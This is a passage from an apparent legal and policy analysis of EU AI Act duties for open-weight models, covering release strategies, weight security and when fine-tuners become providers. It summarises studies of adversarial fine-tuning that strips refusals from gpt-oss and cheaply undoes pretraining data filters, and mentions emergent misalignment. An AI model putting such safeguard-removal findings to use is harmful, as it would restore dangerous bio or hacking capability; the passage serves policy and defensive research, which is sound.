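The retrained model's limited abilities reassured OpenAI. In biology, it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the internal tests. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1. In hacking, training on 264 practice challenges barely helped, and none of the models tested completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" capability in either area.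 For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But their attack on gpt-oss may have fallen short of the worst case, since their training sets were small and they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. They also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing open models, because a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level. The Code's tiers guard against this because they depend on what the model can do, not on what competitors have already published.

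The method of OpenAI's study is still a good example for other publishers, but its result is out of date. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that by July 2026 an open-weight model had completed such an attack, which no model in OpenAI's study could do unaided. A publisher whose model is that capable needs safeguards that last, or a different reason for calling the risk acceptable.

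#### Leaving knowledge out

The main candidate for a lasting safeguard is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions related to biological threats and about as well on everything else.

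The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly broke a safeguard added after training. This matters to a publisher because most people who fine-tune its model will not be trying to make it dangerous.

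Filtering has gaps even in this study. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with that, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes, so it would not stop a model from producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. The models tested were small and deliberately undertrained, with far less compute than a systemic-risk model.

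*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) makes the result look weaker. It estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost under $100 in computing time, even though ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards. That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the real obstacle, and note that the research data sets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

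Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, removed that obstacle in their experiments. They trained models of protein sequences without any viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the sequences they had left out. Filtering hurt the larger models more, which is encouraging, and larger models also cost more to repair. But repairing the largest, with 3 billion parameters, still cost no more than about $80. By the formula used earlier for Ergo, that model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to pre-train. The repair took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 0.4% of that. Protein models are a special case because their missing data is easy to find, so the result is better evidence about computing costs than about how hard it would be to rebuild a language model's knowledge of weapons.

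In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Under the ordinary attack, the filtered model learned the attackers' training questions less well than the unfiltered one (58.5% against 68.9%). A different attack that needed almost no extra resources raised the filtered model's score to 69.3%. They were also able to make the unfiltered model, without removing any knowledge from it, look more resistant than the filtered one.

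They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering, but their results don't fully support this. On questions that the models had not seen during the attack, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54% against 60%, though with three runs of each model it is hard to tell whether that gap is real. Even so, surviving one kind of attack is poor evidence that a safeguard will survive another, so a Model Report that relies on filtering should cover several kinds of attack.

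*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a newer method that goes beyond leaving material out, actively suppressing medical knowledge during pre-training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. But if undoing a filter costs $100, twenty times as much is still only $2,000, and the attacker that the Code uses as its minimum for security has €1 million. This comparison is rough because the models and subjects differ, and the cost should be higher for a model large enough to carry systemic risk.

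#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability in a model near the frontier. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later training. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

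Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which requires the model to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

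The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still a far better hacking tool than its predecessor. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The two scores measure the model as released, not how quickly somebody could train the missing skill back in. An attacker may not need to do that, since the model already solves 81% of the tasks.

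Moonshot therefore justifies publication mainly by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It says it does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a weak comparison for a decision about publishing, because the providers of those closed models can filter requests and ban users. DeepSeek's open model is a better comparison. Even with that comparison, a signatory would still have to show, under Measure 4.1, that a model able to solve 81% of such tasks falls within an acceptable tier.

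The evidence supports filtering as a precaution that takes few resources, but it gives publishers little reason to rely on it. It is safer to assume that a determined attacker can restore most of what the developer removed. The strongest case for publishing a model is still the one OpenAI made in 2025, that the model isn't dangerous enough to withhold even after experts have tried to make it dangerous.

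### Ways to release a model

Publishing at once suits a model that stays well below the dangerous tiers even when fully retrained. Startups, schools and researchers get full use of it immediately, outside experts can study the weights directly, and the provider no longer has to guard them. But the provider learns nothing from real use before the decision becomes final. It may also need more time before release than it planned. For example, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety tests, according to Transformer.

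Offering the model through an API first, which the Code lists as a possible safety mitigation, lets the provider watch how people use it and outsiders test it while it can still be withdrawn. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests of Kimi K3 by the British and American government institutes. TechInformed reports that the institutes found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. They also found that it failed all 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20.

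Moonshot then published the weights. The planned API-only period included only seven working days, compared with the 20 given in the Code as suitable for most evaluations. A period that short is more like a two-stage product launch than a safety measure. To be useful, it has to be long enough for testers to finish and for the provider to reconsider publication.

A signatory that starts with an API should also check that its Model Report covers the later release of the weights. If the report's justification for accepting the risks relies on filters and account bans, publishing the weights undermines it, and Measure 7.6 then requires an update. The Code requires that update before release if a "deliberate change to a model" triggers it. It is debatable whether publishing unchanged weights counts as such a change, but the Code treats release strategy as a source of risk, and an assessment completed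 after the upload would be useless. The signatory should either assess the open release from the start or finish the update before uploading.

Giving the weights only to vetted recipients lets researchers or public bodies examine and adapt a model that is too risky to release to everyone. Commitment 6 still applies because the public cannot download the weights, and a recipient could still leak them, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. The option works best with few recipients and with the weights on machines the provider controls, but that also makes it less attractive to recipients.

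A provider can also publish a weaker version and withhold the stronger one. The weaker version can be a smaller model, or the same model with some knowledge removed. A smaller model is safer, because an attacker would need a great deal of computing power to make up for a general lack of ability, but may need little to restore knowledge of one subject. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The provider can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. The provider has to test the weaker version as an attacker would and continue protecting the stronger one.

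Finally, a signatory may have to keep the weights private, because Measure 4.2 rules out publication when the risks of an open release are unacceptable. It can still sell access to the model if the risks of doing so are acceptable. The decision need not be permanent, since a model that is too dangerous to publish now may be harmless in three years, once software makers have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Until then, the provider must pay to secure the weights, unless it becomes exempt sooner because a stronger model has been released openly.

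### Does publishing one version free the others?

By launch day, a publisher usually has several versions of the model: the base model, saved copies from earlier in training, a helpful-only version for its testers, and perhaps a version that still has hazardous knowledge the publisher removed from later ones. The Code says signatories protect "a model until its parameters are made publicly available for download". It does not say whether publishing one version ends the duty for all of them.

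A provider that publishes one version of a model still seems to have a duty to protect the versions it keeps secret. A provider could argue that the duty is over because the glossary allows different versions to belong to the same model, and that model is now public. But if "model" includes all the versions, "its parameters" should include all their parameters, and most of those are still secret. The glossary leaves the choice of versions to the context, which is fairly clear here because Appendix 4 protects "unreleased" parameters and the Code's purpose is to limit systemic risk. If publishing one version ended the duty, a signatory in Moonshot's position could publish the version that solves 81% of the hacking tasks and leave the 90.5% version unguarded on the same day.

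The duty is better read as ending separately for each version. This is less burdensome than it sounds, because the stronger open model required by the open-model exemption can be the company's own. A copy saved halfway through training will normally be inferior to the finished model, so publishing the finished model should also end the duty for that copy.

The helpful-only version is usually at least as capable as the published one, so the exemption doesn't cover it. But an attacker could make something similar from the public files, so theft would add little risk, and a company could reasonably argue for lighter protection under the Act. As a signatory to the Code, however, it has promised to meet its Security Goal for every version that remains covered. It can avoid the argument by securely deleting any version it no longer needs.

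### Duties that continue after publication

Most of the Safety and Security chapter still applies after the weights are published. Measure 3.5 requires the publisher to monitor the model for as long as it is on the market. The publisher cannot see what people do with their own copies, but most of the methods the Code suggests don't depend on usage logs. It can watch public forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of its model, offer rewards and reporting forms, and follow outside evaluations. It could also regularly test the most popular modified versions on model hubs to see how the modifications have changed the model. A publisher that also runs the model in its own products must monitor it there too.

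Independent evaluators must have free access to the model after release, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. For the published version, the download can be enough. But the Code also gives evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. A publisher may therefore have to keep that version available to selected outsiders and protect it from everyone else, so it may not be able to solve the problem of extra versions by deleting them all.

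It is unclear when monitoring ends. Under the glossary, it ends when the model is retired from the market, and a publisher could retire a model by taking down its download page. Copies would remain on other sites, and the risk would be much the same. Read literally, the Code would let the publisher stop monitoring then, but the AI Office might well object if a popular model were still spreading.

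Signatories also need to update the Model Report whenever something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risks. For an open model, that can happen without any action by the provider, for instance when somebody finds a cheaper way to restore a missing skill. A signatory that had published a model in September 2026, relying mainly on data filtering to justify the release, would have had good reason to update its report after the October results. It could no longer withdraw the model, but it could warn users, help others defend themselves, and change its plans for the next model.

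If the model is among the provider's most capable on the market, an update is also due at least every six months. The Code waives this when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. New tools and better ways of using a model can make the same weights considerably more capable, so it would be risky for a publisher to assume that its model qualifies for the waiver just because the files never change.

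Signatories must still report serious incidents after publication. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. If the model was a downloaded copy, the signatory may learn this months after the event, from press reports. Under the Code, the report should include the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, but only to the best of the signatory's knowledge, and the signatory may record what it doesn't yet know. Signatories must also make it easy for users and for companies that modify the model to report incidents. These reports are probably a publisher's most useful source of information, since users and modifying companies have the logs.

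The provider's own servers still need protection. They may hold the next model and unreleased versions that Commitment 6 covers. Even a company that has published all its weights should be careful about relying on the point where the Code's security commitment ends, because Article 55(1)(d) separately mentions the model's physical infrastructure. An intruder could still alter the copy that answers customers' queries, or replace the files on the download page with a version that has a hidden fault.

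A publisher can sign the weights to guard against replaced files, a simple precaution that the Code does not mention. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for the weights, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones the publisher signed. This is stronger than posting a hash next to the download, because an intruder who can replace the files can usually replace the hash too. The secret key should never be on the server that hosts the files, and the public key should be available from more than one place. Users who check the signature can distinguish the original from the many altered copies that will soon carry the same name, but a signature does not protect users who don't check it, or show that the model is safe.

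## When fine-tuning an open model brings the security duty with it

Once a provider has published a model, anyone can retrain it, and each retrained copy has new weights that stay private until somebody publishes them. The original provider cannot protect those weights. The person who retrained the model may have to protect them, but only if the law treats that person as the provider of a new model. Recital 97 of the AI Act provides that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". But *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that neither the recital nor the Act's definition of a provider makes clear what a model is, so it is uncertain when a modified model has its own provider. The Commission answers this question in paragraphs 57 to 68 of the Guidelines.

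### The one-third criterion

A downstream modifier is someone who changes a model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. In the European Commission's view, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Few companies could measure that reliably, so the Commission adds an indicative criterion that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, the criterion applies only to downstream actors. Further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it takes.

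For large dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token, the Guidelines offer the approximation used earlier for Ergo, 6 × parameters (P) × training tokens. A dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens therefore used

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with the reported figure for Llama 3.1 405B. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each further token costs about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so a modifier reaches the line after about 5.2 trillion tokens.

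| Further training | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Provider if the original compute is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.006% | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.6% | No | No |
| 2 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10^24 | 13% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out and the criterion amounts to a third of the original number of tokens. This doesn't hold for methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. LoRA takes less compute per token, so the modifier can use more tokens before meeting the criterion.

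Synthetic data has the opposite effect. When a provider trains a systemic-risk model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute used to generate the data, including any data the provider discarded. The same presumably applies to a modifier. Suppose the modifier has the 405-billion-parameter model write 100 answers to each question and trains on the best ten. Generating a token takes about 2P operations, and the model generates ten tokens for each one kept, so each training token takes 6P + 10 × 2P = 26P operations instead of 6P. The modifier then reaches the threshold after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

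Even so, most companies' fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation. At that rate, training on 5.2 trillion tokens would take about 7.1 million chip-hours, while training on one billion would take about 1,400. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

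### When the modifier does not know the original compute

A modifier may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train the original model. The European Commission's FAQ lists computational resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but not in the information they must give to companies building on the model. The modifier can usually count the parameters in the downloaded file, but the number of training tokens is harder to find, and the modifier cannot use the formula without it.

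If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, paragraph 61 of the Guidelines sets a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example, that lowers the threshold from 5.2 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion, so a company that trains the model on two trillion tokens becomes a provider only if the fixed threshold applies.

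The gap widens as models grow. With an original model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the ordinary line would be 10^26, thirty times the fallback. So a modifier planning a large run has good reason to ask the original provider for the number, or to work out a defensible estimate. The Guidelines allow an error margin of 30%. (For a model that the Commission has designated despite its using less than 10^25 FLOP, not knowing can raise the line. A third of 6 × 10^24 is 2 × 10^24, which is below the fallback.)

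For a model without systemic risk, the fallback threshold is much lower, at a third of 10^23 FLOP. A company that crosses it becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright but no security duty under Article 55.

### Pushing a smaller model over 10^25

A modifier can also start from an open model below the systemic-risk threshold and train it past 10^25 FLOP. Under recital 111, the cumulative compute includes fine-tuning, so *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the threshold. The Guidelines also include the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer starts from. If a company adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP to a base of 5 × 10^24, it has more than doubled the original compute, so it is a provider. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that its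 model has high-impact capabilities.

Now suppose the base used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. Under the AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a modifier that knew or should have known the original compute would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model as soon as the total passed 10^25 FLOP. The draft included this rule because nobody would have assessed the base for systemic risk. The final Guidelines leave it out.

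The omission matters only for bases between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A smaller base needs more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the 10^25 threshold, which is over a third of its original compute, so anyone who pushes it past the threshold meets the one-third criterion anyway. Relying on this gap is risky because the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission can designate the resulting model, and two companies that split a training run to stay below the line would have trouble showing that neither was acting for the other.

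### What a modifier takes on by crossing the line

If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier becomes a provider, paragraph 67 of the Guidelines presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. Under paragraph 68, the modifier must comply with the obligations for providers of systemic-risk models and notify the Commission, often before training starts. All of Article 55 then applies, including its cybersecurity duty.

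The paragraph 67 presumption depends on the original model's classification, so it does not apply if the original provider has persuaded the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. But the modified model's total compute is still above 10^25, so the modifier would have to make the same case for its own model. The original provider's success would be good evidence for a modifier whose changes had added little.

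The Commission's FAQ describes the obligations for significant modifications more narrowly, as limited to documenting the changes and the new training data, and does not mention Article 55 in that context. *General-purpose AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS, also describes a modifier's obligations as limited to the modification. A company that read only these two documents could conclude that it had no security duty.

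That conclusion is probably wrong. The limit comes from recital 109, which gives the example of adding to existing technical documentation. In the Guidelines, the Commission applies the limit to the documentation, the copyright policy and the summary of training content, then covers systemic-risk models under a separate heading, without the limit. In the text of the Code that Zacherl reproduces, a recital likewise limits a modifier's commitments under the Transparency Chapter to the modification, but the recitals of the Safety and Security Chapter contain nothing equivalent. The FAQ is best read as a summary of the ordinary case, in which the modified model has no systemic risk.

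One change made during drafting supports a narrower reading of the modifier's obligations. The AI Office's draft said explicitly that a modifier's systemic-risk obligations "are not limited to the modification" and that the modifier should assess and mitigate the risks anew. The Commission dropped those words from the final version. A modifier could argue that the Commission did so on purpose, but would then have to explain why paragraph 68 refers to the obligations without qualification.

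Whether the duty covers only the modification or the full model makes little practical difference for security. The base weights are public, so the only secret in the modified model is the difference between the new weights and the old ones. Anyone who obtained that difference could rebuild the whole model by adding it to the public weights. With LoRA, the difference is a separate, much smaller file. A duty limited to the modification would therefore require nearly the same protection as a duty covering the full model. The scope of the duty matters much more for evaluation, where testing only the changes would take far less work than testing everything the model can do.

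### Protecting the modified weights

Suppose a Dutch company that has signed the Code trains the 405-billion-parameter model on six trillion more tokens. That is enough additional training to make the company the provider of a new systemic-risk model. Commitment 6 ends for a model when "its parameters" are available for download. Only the base model's parameters have been published, so the commitment still applies to the company's modified model.

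If the fine-tuned model is stronger than every open model, the company has to meet the same Security Goal as a developer that trained its model from scratch, even though a thief could already download the base model. The company can phase in the security measures, which suits fine-tuning well because the weights are identical to the public ones when fine-tuning starts, so there is nothing to steal yet.

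More often, the fine-tuned model will be weaker than some other open model, and the open-model exemption then frees the company from Commitment 6. A model built on last year's open weights, for example, may well be weaker than this year's best. But fine-tuning tends to improve a model in one field. If the Dutch company has specialised its model in finding software flaws, it may get the same split result as the company in the earlier example, and should keep protecting the weights.

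If the company publishes its model straight after training, Commitment 6 ends on the day of the upload, so the company has to guard the weights only during training and testing. It cannot shorten this period by posting each saved copy during training, because posting a copy would place it on the market, and a signatory must first finish its Model Report and find the risks acceptable.

A modifier may be much smaller than the original developer. The Code lets small and medium-sized signatories put less detail in their Model Reports, but Commitment 6 contains no similar relief. A company of 40 people would therefore need to plan for the same criminal gang as a company of 4,000. The smaller company might also try to reduce its evaluation work by using the public base as a "similarly safe" reference model, but this would not change its security commitment.

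### Fine-tuning on someone else's servers

Many customers fine-tune a model through an API. They upload data, the company running the service trains a private version on its own machines, and the customers query that version without receiving the weights. Under footnote 13 of the Guidelines, whether the original provider or the customer has modified the model is assessed case by case. Who controls the weights may be an important factor.

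When the original provider runs the service and keeps the weights, that factor points to the provider. The customer's version is then a further stage of the provider's model, and the provider has to secure it, since the customer has no access to the servers and could not encrypt or monitor anything on them. If the provider has published its base model, its customers' versions are among the unpublished weights it still holds. The public base does not exempt a version that is at least as strong, although a stronger open model from elsewhere may exempt it.

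Open models complicate this, because a cloud company with no connection to the original developer can offer the same service. The cloud company controls the weights, but the customer chooses the data, pays for the training and may sell the result under its own name. The definition of a provider covers a company that has a model developed for it, which suggests that the customer is the provider. Control of the finished weights also suggests this if the customer can download them, but otherwise it suggests that the cloud company is the provider.

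This conflict will seldom matter now, since hardly anyone buys five trillion tokens of fine-tuning from a cloud service. A customer that does should have the contract specify who secures the weights, who may copy them, and who deletes them when the contract ends. Those terms wouldn't bind the AI Office, but without them the customer could be legally responsible for weights that only the cloud company can protect.

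### Merged and distilled models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. It normally works only if the models have the same architecture, and it takes almost no compute. But under paragraph 118 of the Guidelines, the compute used to train the original models counts towards the merged model's total. Somebody could merge two separately trained open models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each in a few hours on a single machine, and the merged model's total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold.

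It is less clear whether that person is the model's provider. The averaging alone takes far less than a third of the original compute, but if the modification includes training the second model, the figure is 100%. Paragraph 118 concerns the merged model's total compute and doesn't settle how to measure the modification. The underlying test is more sensible here, because many merges change a model's abilities very little. A merge that produced a much stronger model would meet that test regardless of the compute used.

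Distillation trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Under paragraph 119, the compute that trained the stronger model doesn't count. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on ten trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by an open model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the synthetic data adds about 2 × 10^23 if the company keeps the data private. The total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold.

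The company is clearly the provider of its new model, because it developed that model. It has no security duty under Article 55 unless the model in fact has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025), a legal analysis of modified models, proposes a stricter approach to distillation for the lower threshold that applies to general-purpose models. It would presume that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption would suit the systemic-risk threshold too, because a distilled model can come close to its teacher with a fraction of the compute, which makes compute a poor guide to how much its theft would matter.

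If the company starts from another open model's weights instead of from scratch, it is modifying that model, so the one-third criterion applies to that model's compute, not the teacher's.

### Licences that exclude the EU

A company can also become a provider without training anything, if it brings a system to the EU market that is built on a model whose developer has excluded the EU. Under paragraph 56 of the Guidelines, the amount of compute is then irrelevant. A software firm that put an excluded systemic-risk model into its customer-service product would have to meet the duties of notification, evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting. It would probably also breach the licence.

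As long as the firm uses the weights as published, it has no secret weights to protect. But under the Guidelines, anything a provider does to its own model is part of that model's lifecycle, and this firm is now the provider. If it fine-tunes the model, the new weights would therefore fall under Article 55, even after a run of only one billion tokens. The same run on a model without the exclusion would create no security duty for the firm. The Commission may not have intended this, and the firm could argue that it is still a downstream modifier with regard to the training. Even so, a company choosing between open models should first check each licence for such an exclusion.

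Other licence terms have less effect. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that commercial providers restrict fine-tuning, or state in the licence that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider. Orrick warns that such terms may be incompatible with an open-source licence and its exemptions. This matters less for systemic-risk models, which don't qualify for those exemptions anyway. A licence also can't decide who the provider is under the Act, though it may stop the modifier from claiming ignorance.

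Hacker and Holweg add that anyone who puts their own name on someone else's general-purpose model should count as its provider, by analogy with a rule in Article 25 on high-risk systems. The Guidelines contain no such rule. If a court accepted the analogy, a company that renamed an unmodified open model would take on most of the duties in Article 55, but it would again have no secret weights to protect.

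### Changes too cheap to count

The one-third criterion measures compute, and some dangerous changes take very little of it. OpenAI's researchers trained away nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, and in the experiments on protein models, restoring the knowledge that filtering had removed took about 0.4% of the pre-training compute, roughly an eightieth of what the criterion requires. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists this as a drawback of compute thresholds, along with the ease of stopping just below them. Companies can also build on each other's modifications. If three unconnected companies modify a model in turn, and each adds just under a third of the compute already used to train the version it receives, the final model will have taken about 2.4 times the original compute without any of them becoming a provider.

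Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If Article 55 applied only to original providers, the organisation would have no obligations under it, and the original provider would have none for a change it didn't make. They also cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. A company could therefore make a model more dangerous without meaning to and, under that rule, would have no duty to find out.

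Part of the Commission's defence is that a public model may have thousands of modified versions, most of them harmless, so requiring each modifier to test for systemic risk would mainly burden small firms and hobbyists. Hacker and Holweg accept that such a rule would be onerous, and that a compute threshold is clear and easy to enforce. A testing rule would also do little to stop people who strip out safeguards to do harm, since they are unlikely to notify the Commission.

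Another part of the defence is that the original provider should foresee small modifications. This follows from the Commission's reason for holding those who make large modifications responsible, which is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such modifications change the systemic risk. A provider that publishes weights knows that people will train away the model's refusals, and the Code requires it to take this into account before deciding to publish. The provider is therefore answerable for small modifications, because it made them possible.

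This answer works well for the removal of safeguards, which is predictable and much the same every time. It works less well when a modifier adds something new, such as a private dataset the original provider has never seen. It doesn't work at all if the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, because then nobody had to assess those risks. Even a careful original provider can only assess the risk in advance.

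Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a short structured check of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the check revealed major new risks. They wrote about the draft thresholds, but the final Guidelines leave some room for their approach, because the actual test is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third compute criterion is only an indicator of such a change. The FAQ leaves less room because it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Even so, the FAQ may not protect a company that deliberately trained a model to be better at something dangerous. Hacker and Holweg also argue that modifiers may be liable under product liability and tort law even if they are not providers, but this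 liability would apply only after harm had occurred.

The one-third criterion is easiest to defend for weight security when a modification is easy to repeat, as removing refusals is, because a thief gains almost nothing by stealing such a copy. But some modifications that take little compute are hard to repeat. A security firm might fine-tune a leading open model on 20,000 software flaws that it has found and never disclosed. The run could cost a few thousand dollars and use far less compute than the criterion's threshold, but a thief without the firm's data could not reproduce it. The stolen weights might be a better hacking tool than any model available for download, and under the criterion nobody would have had a duty under Article 55 to protect them.

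## Is it worth guarding weights when comparable models are open?

The law may leave the security firm's valuable model weights unprotected. But critics of weight security argue that companies spend money guarding weights that are hardly worth stealing, because anyone can download an equally good model.

### The futility argument

Stealing a model helps a thief only if it lets the thief do something new. If a public website already offers an equally capable model, the theft changes nothing, but preventing it still costs the owner money. Security also slows research, because engineers have to wait for a second person's approval and work through interfaces that limit how much data can leave.

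*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare newsletter, comes close to this position. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. By June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were telling organisations to prepare for attackers who use AI. Uren read this advice as an admission that nobody can now confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, and agreed.

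Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, went further in the autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes an earlier post arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with similar hacking ability. More than a month after its weights came out, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed. Lambert thought a Mythos leak would have caused more security incidents, but expected it to accelerate existing trends rather than create a new kind of danger.

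Open models can also be cheaper to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models on a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got about as far as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 per attempt instead of $85. A criminal who can run an open model at that price has little reason to steal a closed one at the same level.

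Uren was writing about who should have access to a model and Lambert about an accidental release, but both arguments bear on theft. Uren's covers models that open ones have caught up with, while Lambert's extends to a model well ahead of every open one, as Mythos was in April. The Code reflects the argument only for models that have fallen behind. Commitment 6 exempts a model inferior to one that anyone can download, but leading models stay covered however soon an open model is likely to overtake them.

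### What a theft adds

Both sides are arguing about marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. If a gang could cause €50 million of damage with the best open model and €52 million with a stolen one, the marginal risk of the theft is €2 million.

The Code's definition of cyber risk, as reproduced by Zacherl, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That phrase implies a comparison with what attackers can already do, but the definition doesn't specify whether this includes what they can do with open models already in circulation. For theft, the exemption in Commitment 6 does take those models into account.

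A rough formula for the benefit of guarding a model is

benefit = p × h × T,

where p is the amount by which protection reduces the chance of a theft, h is the extra harm a thief would do each month, and T is the number of months until an equally good model is open to everyone. Suppose protection reduces the chance of theft by 10 percentage points and a thief would do an extra €5 million of harm a month. If an open model catches up in three months, guarding the weights is worth €1.5 million. If it takes six months, the figure is €3 million. For a model that is worse than an open one at everything dangerous, h is close to zero, so the benefit is too. Lambert's position amounts to saying that h is modest even for a leading model.

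The usual objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases add up. If each of ten successive open releases raises the damage attackers can do by 7%, that damage almost doubles (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97), even though no single release looked important compared with the one before. OpenAI's researchers gave the same warning when they tested gpt-oss.

This objection is strong against a company that justifies publishing a model by pointing to slightly weaker ones. It is much weaker against the exemption in Commitment 6, because an exempt model must be inferior to one that is already public, so stealing it can't give anyone a more capable model than they can already get. The objection applies more to a company that hasn't signed the Code if it argues under the Act that its model needs little protection because it is only slightly better than an open one. The next company could then say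 the same about a model that is slightly better again.

### Harms that an open model does not cancel

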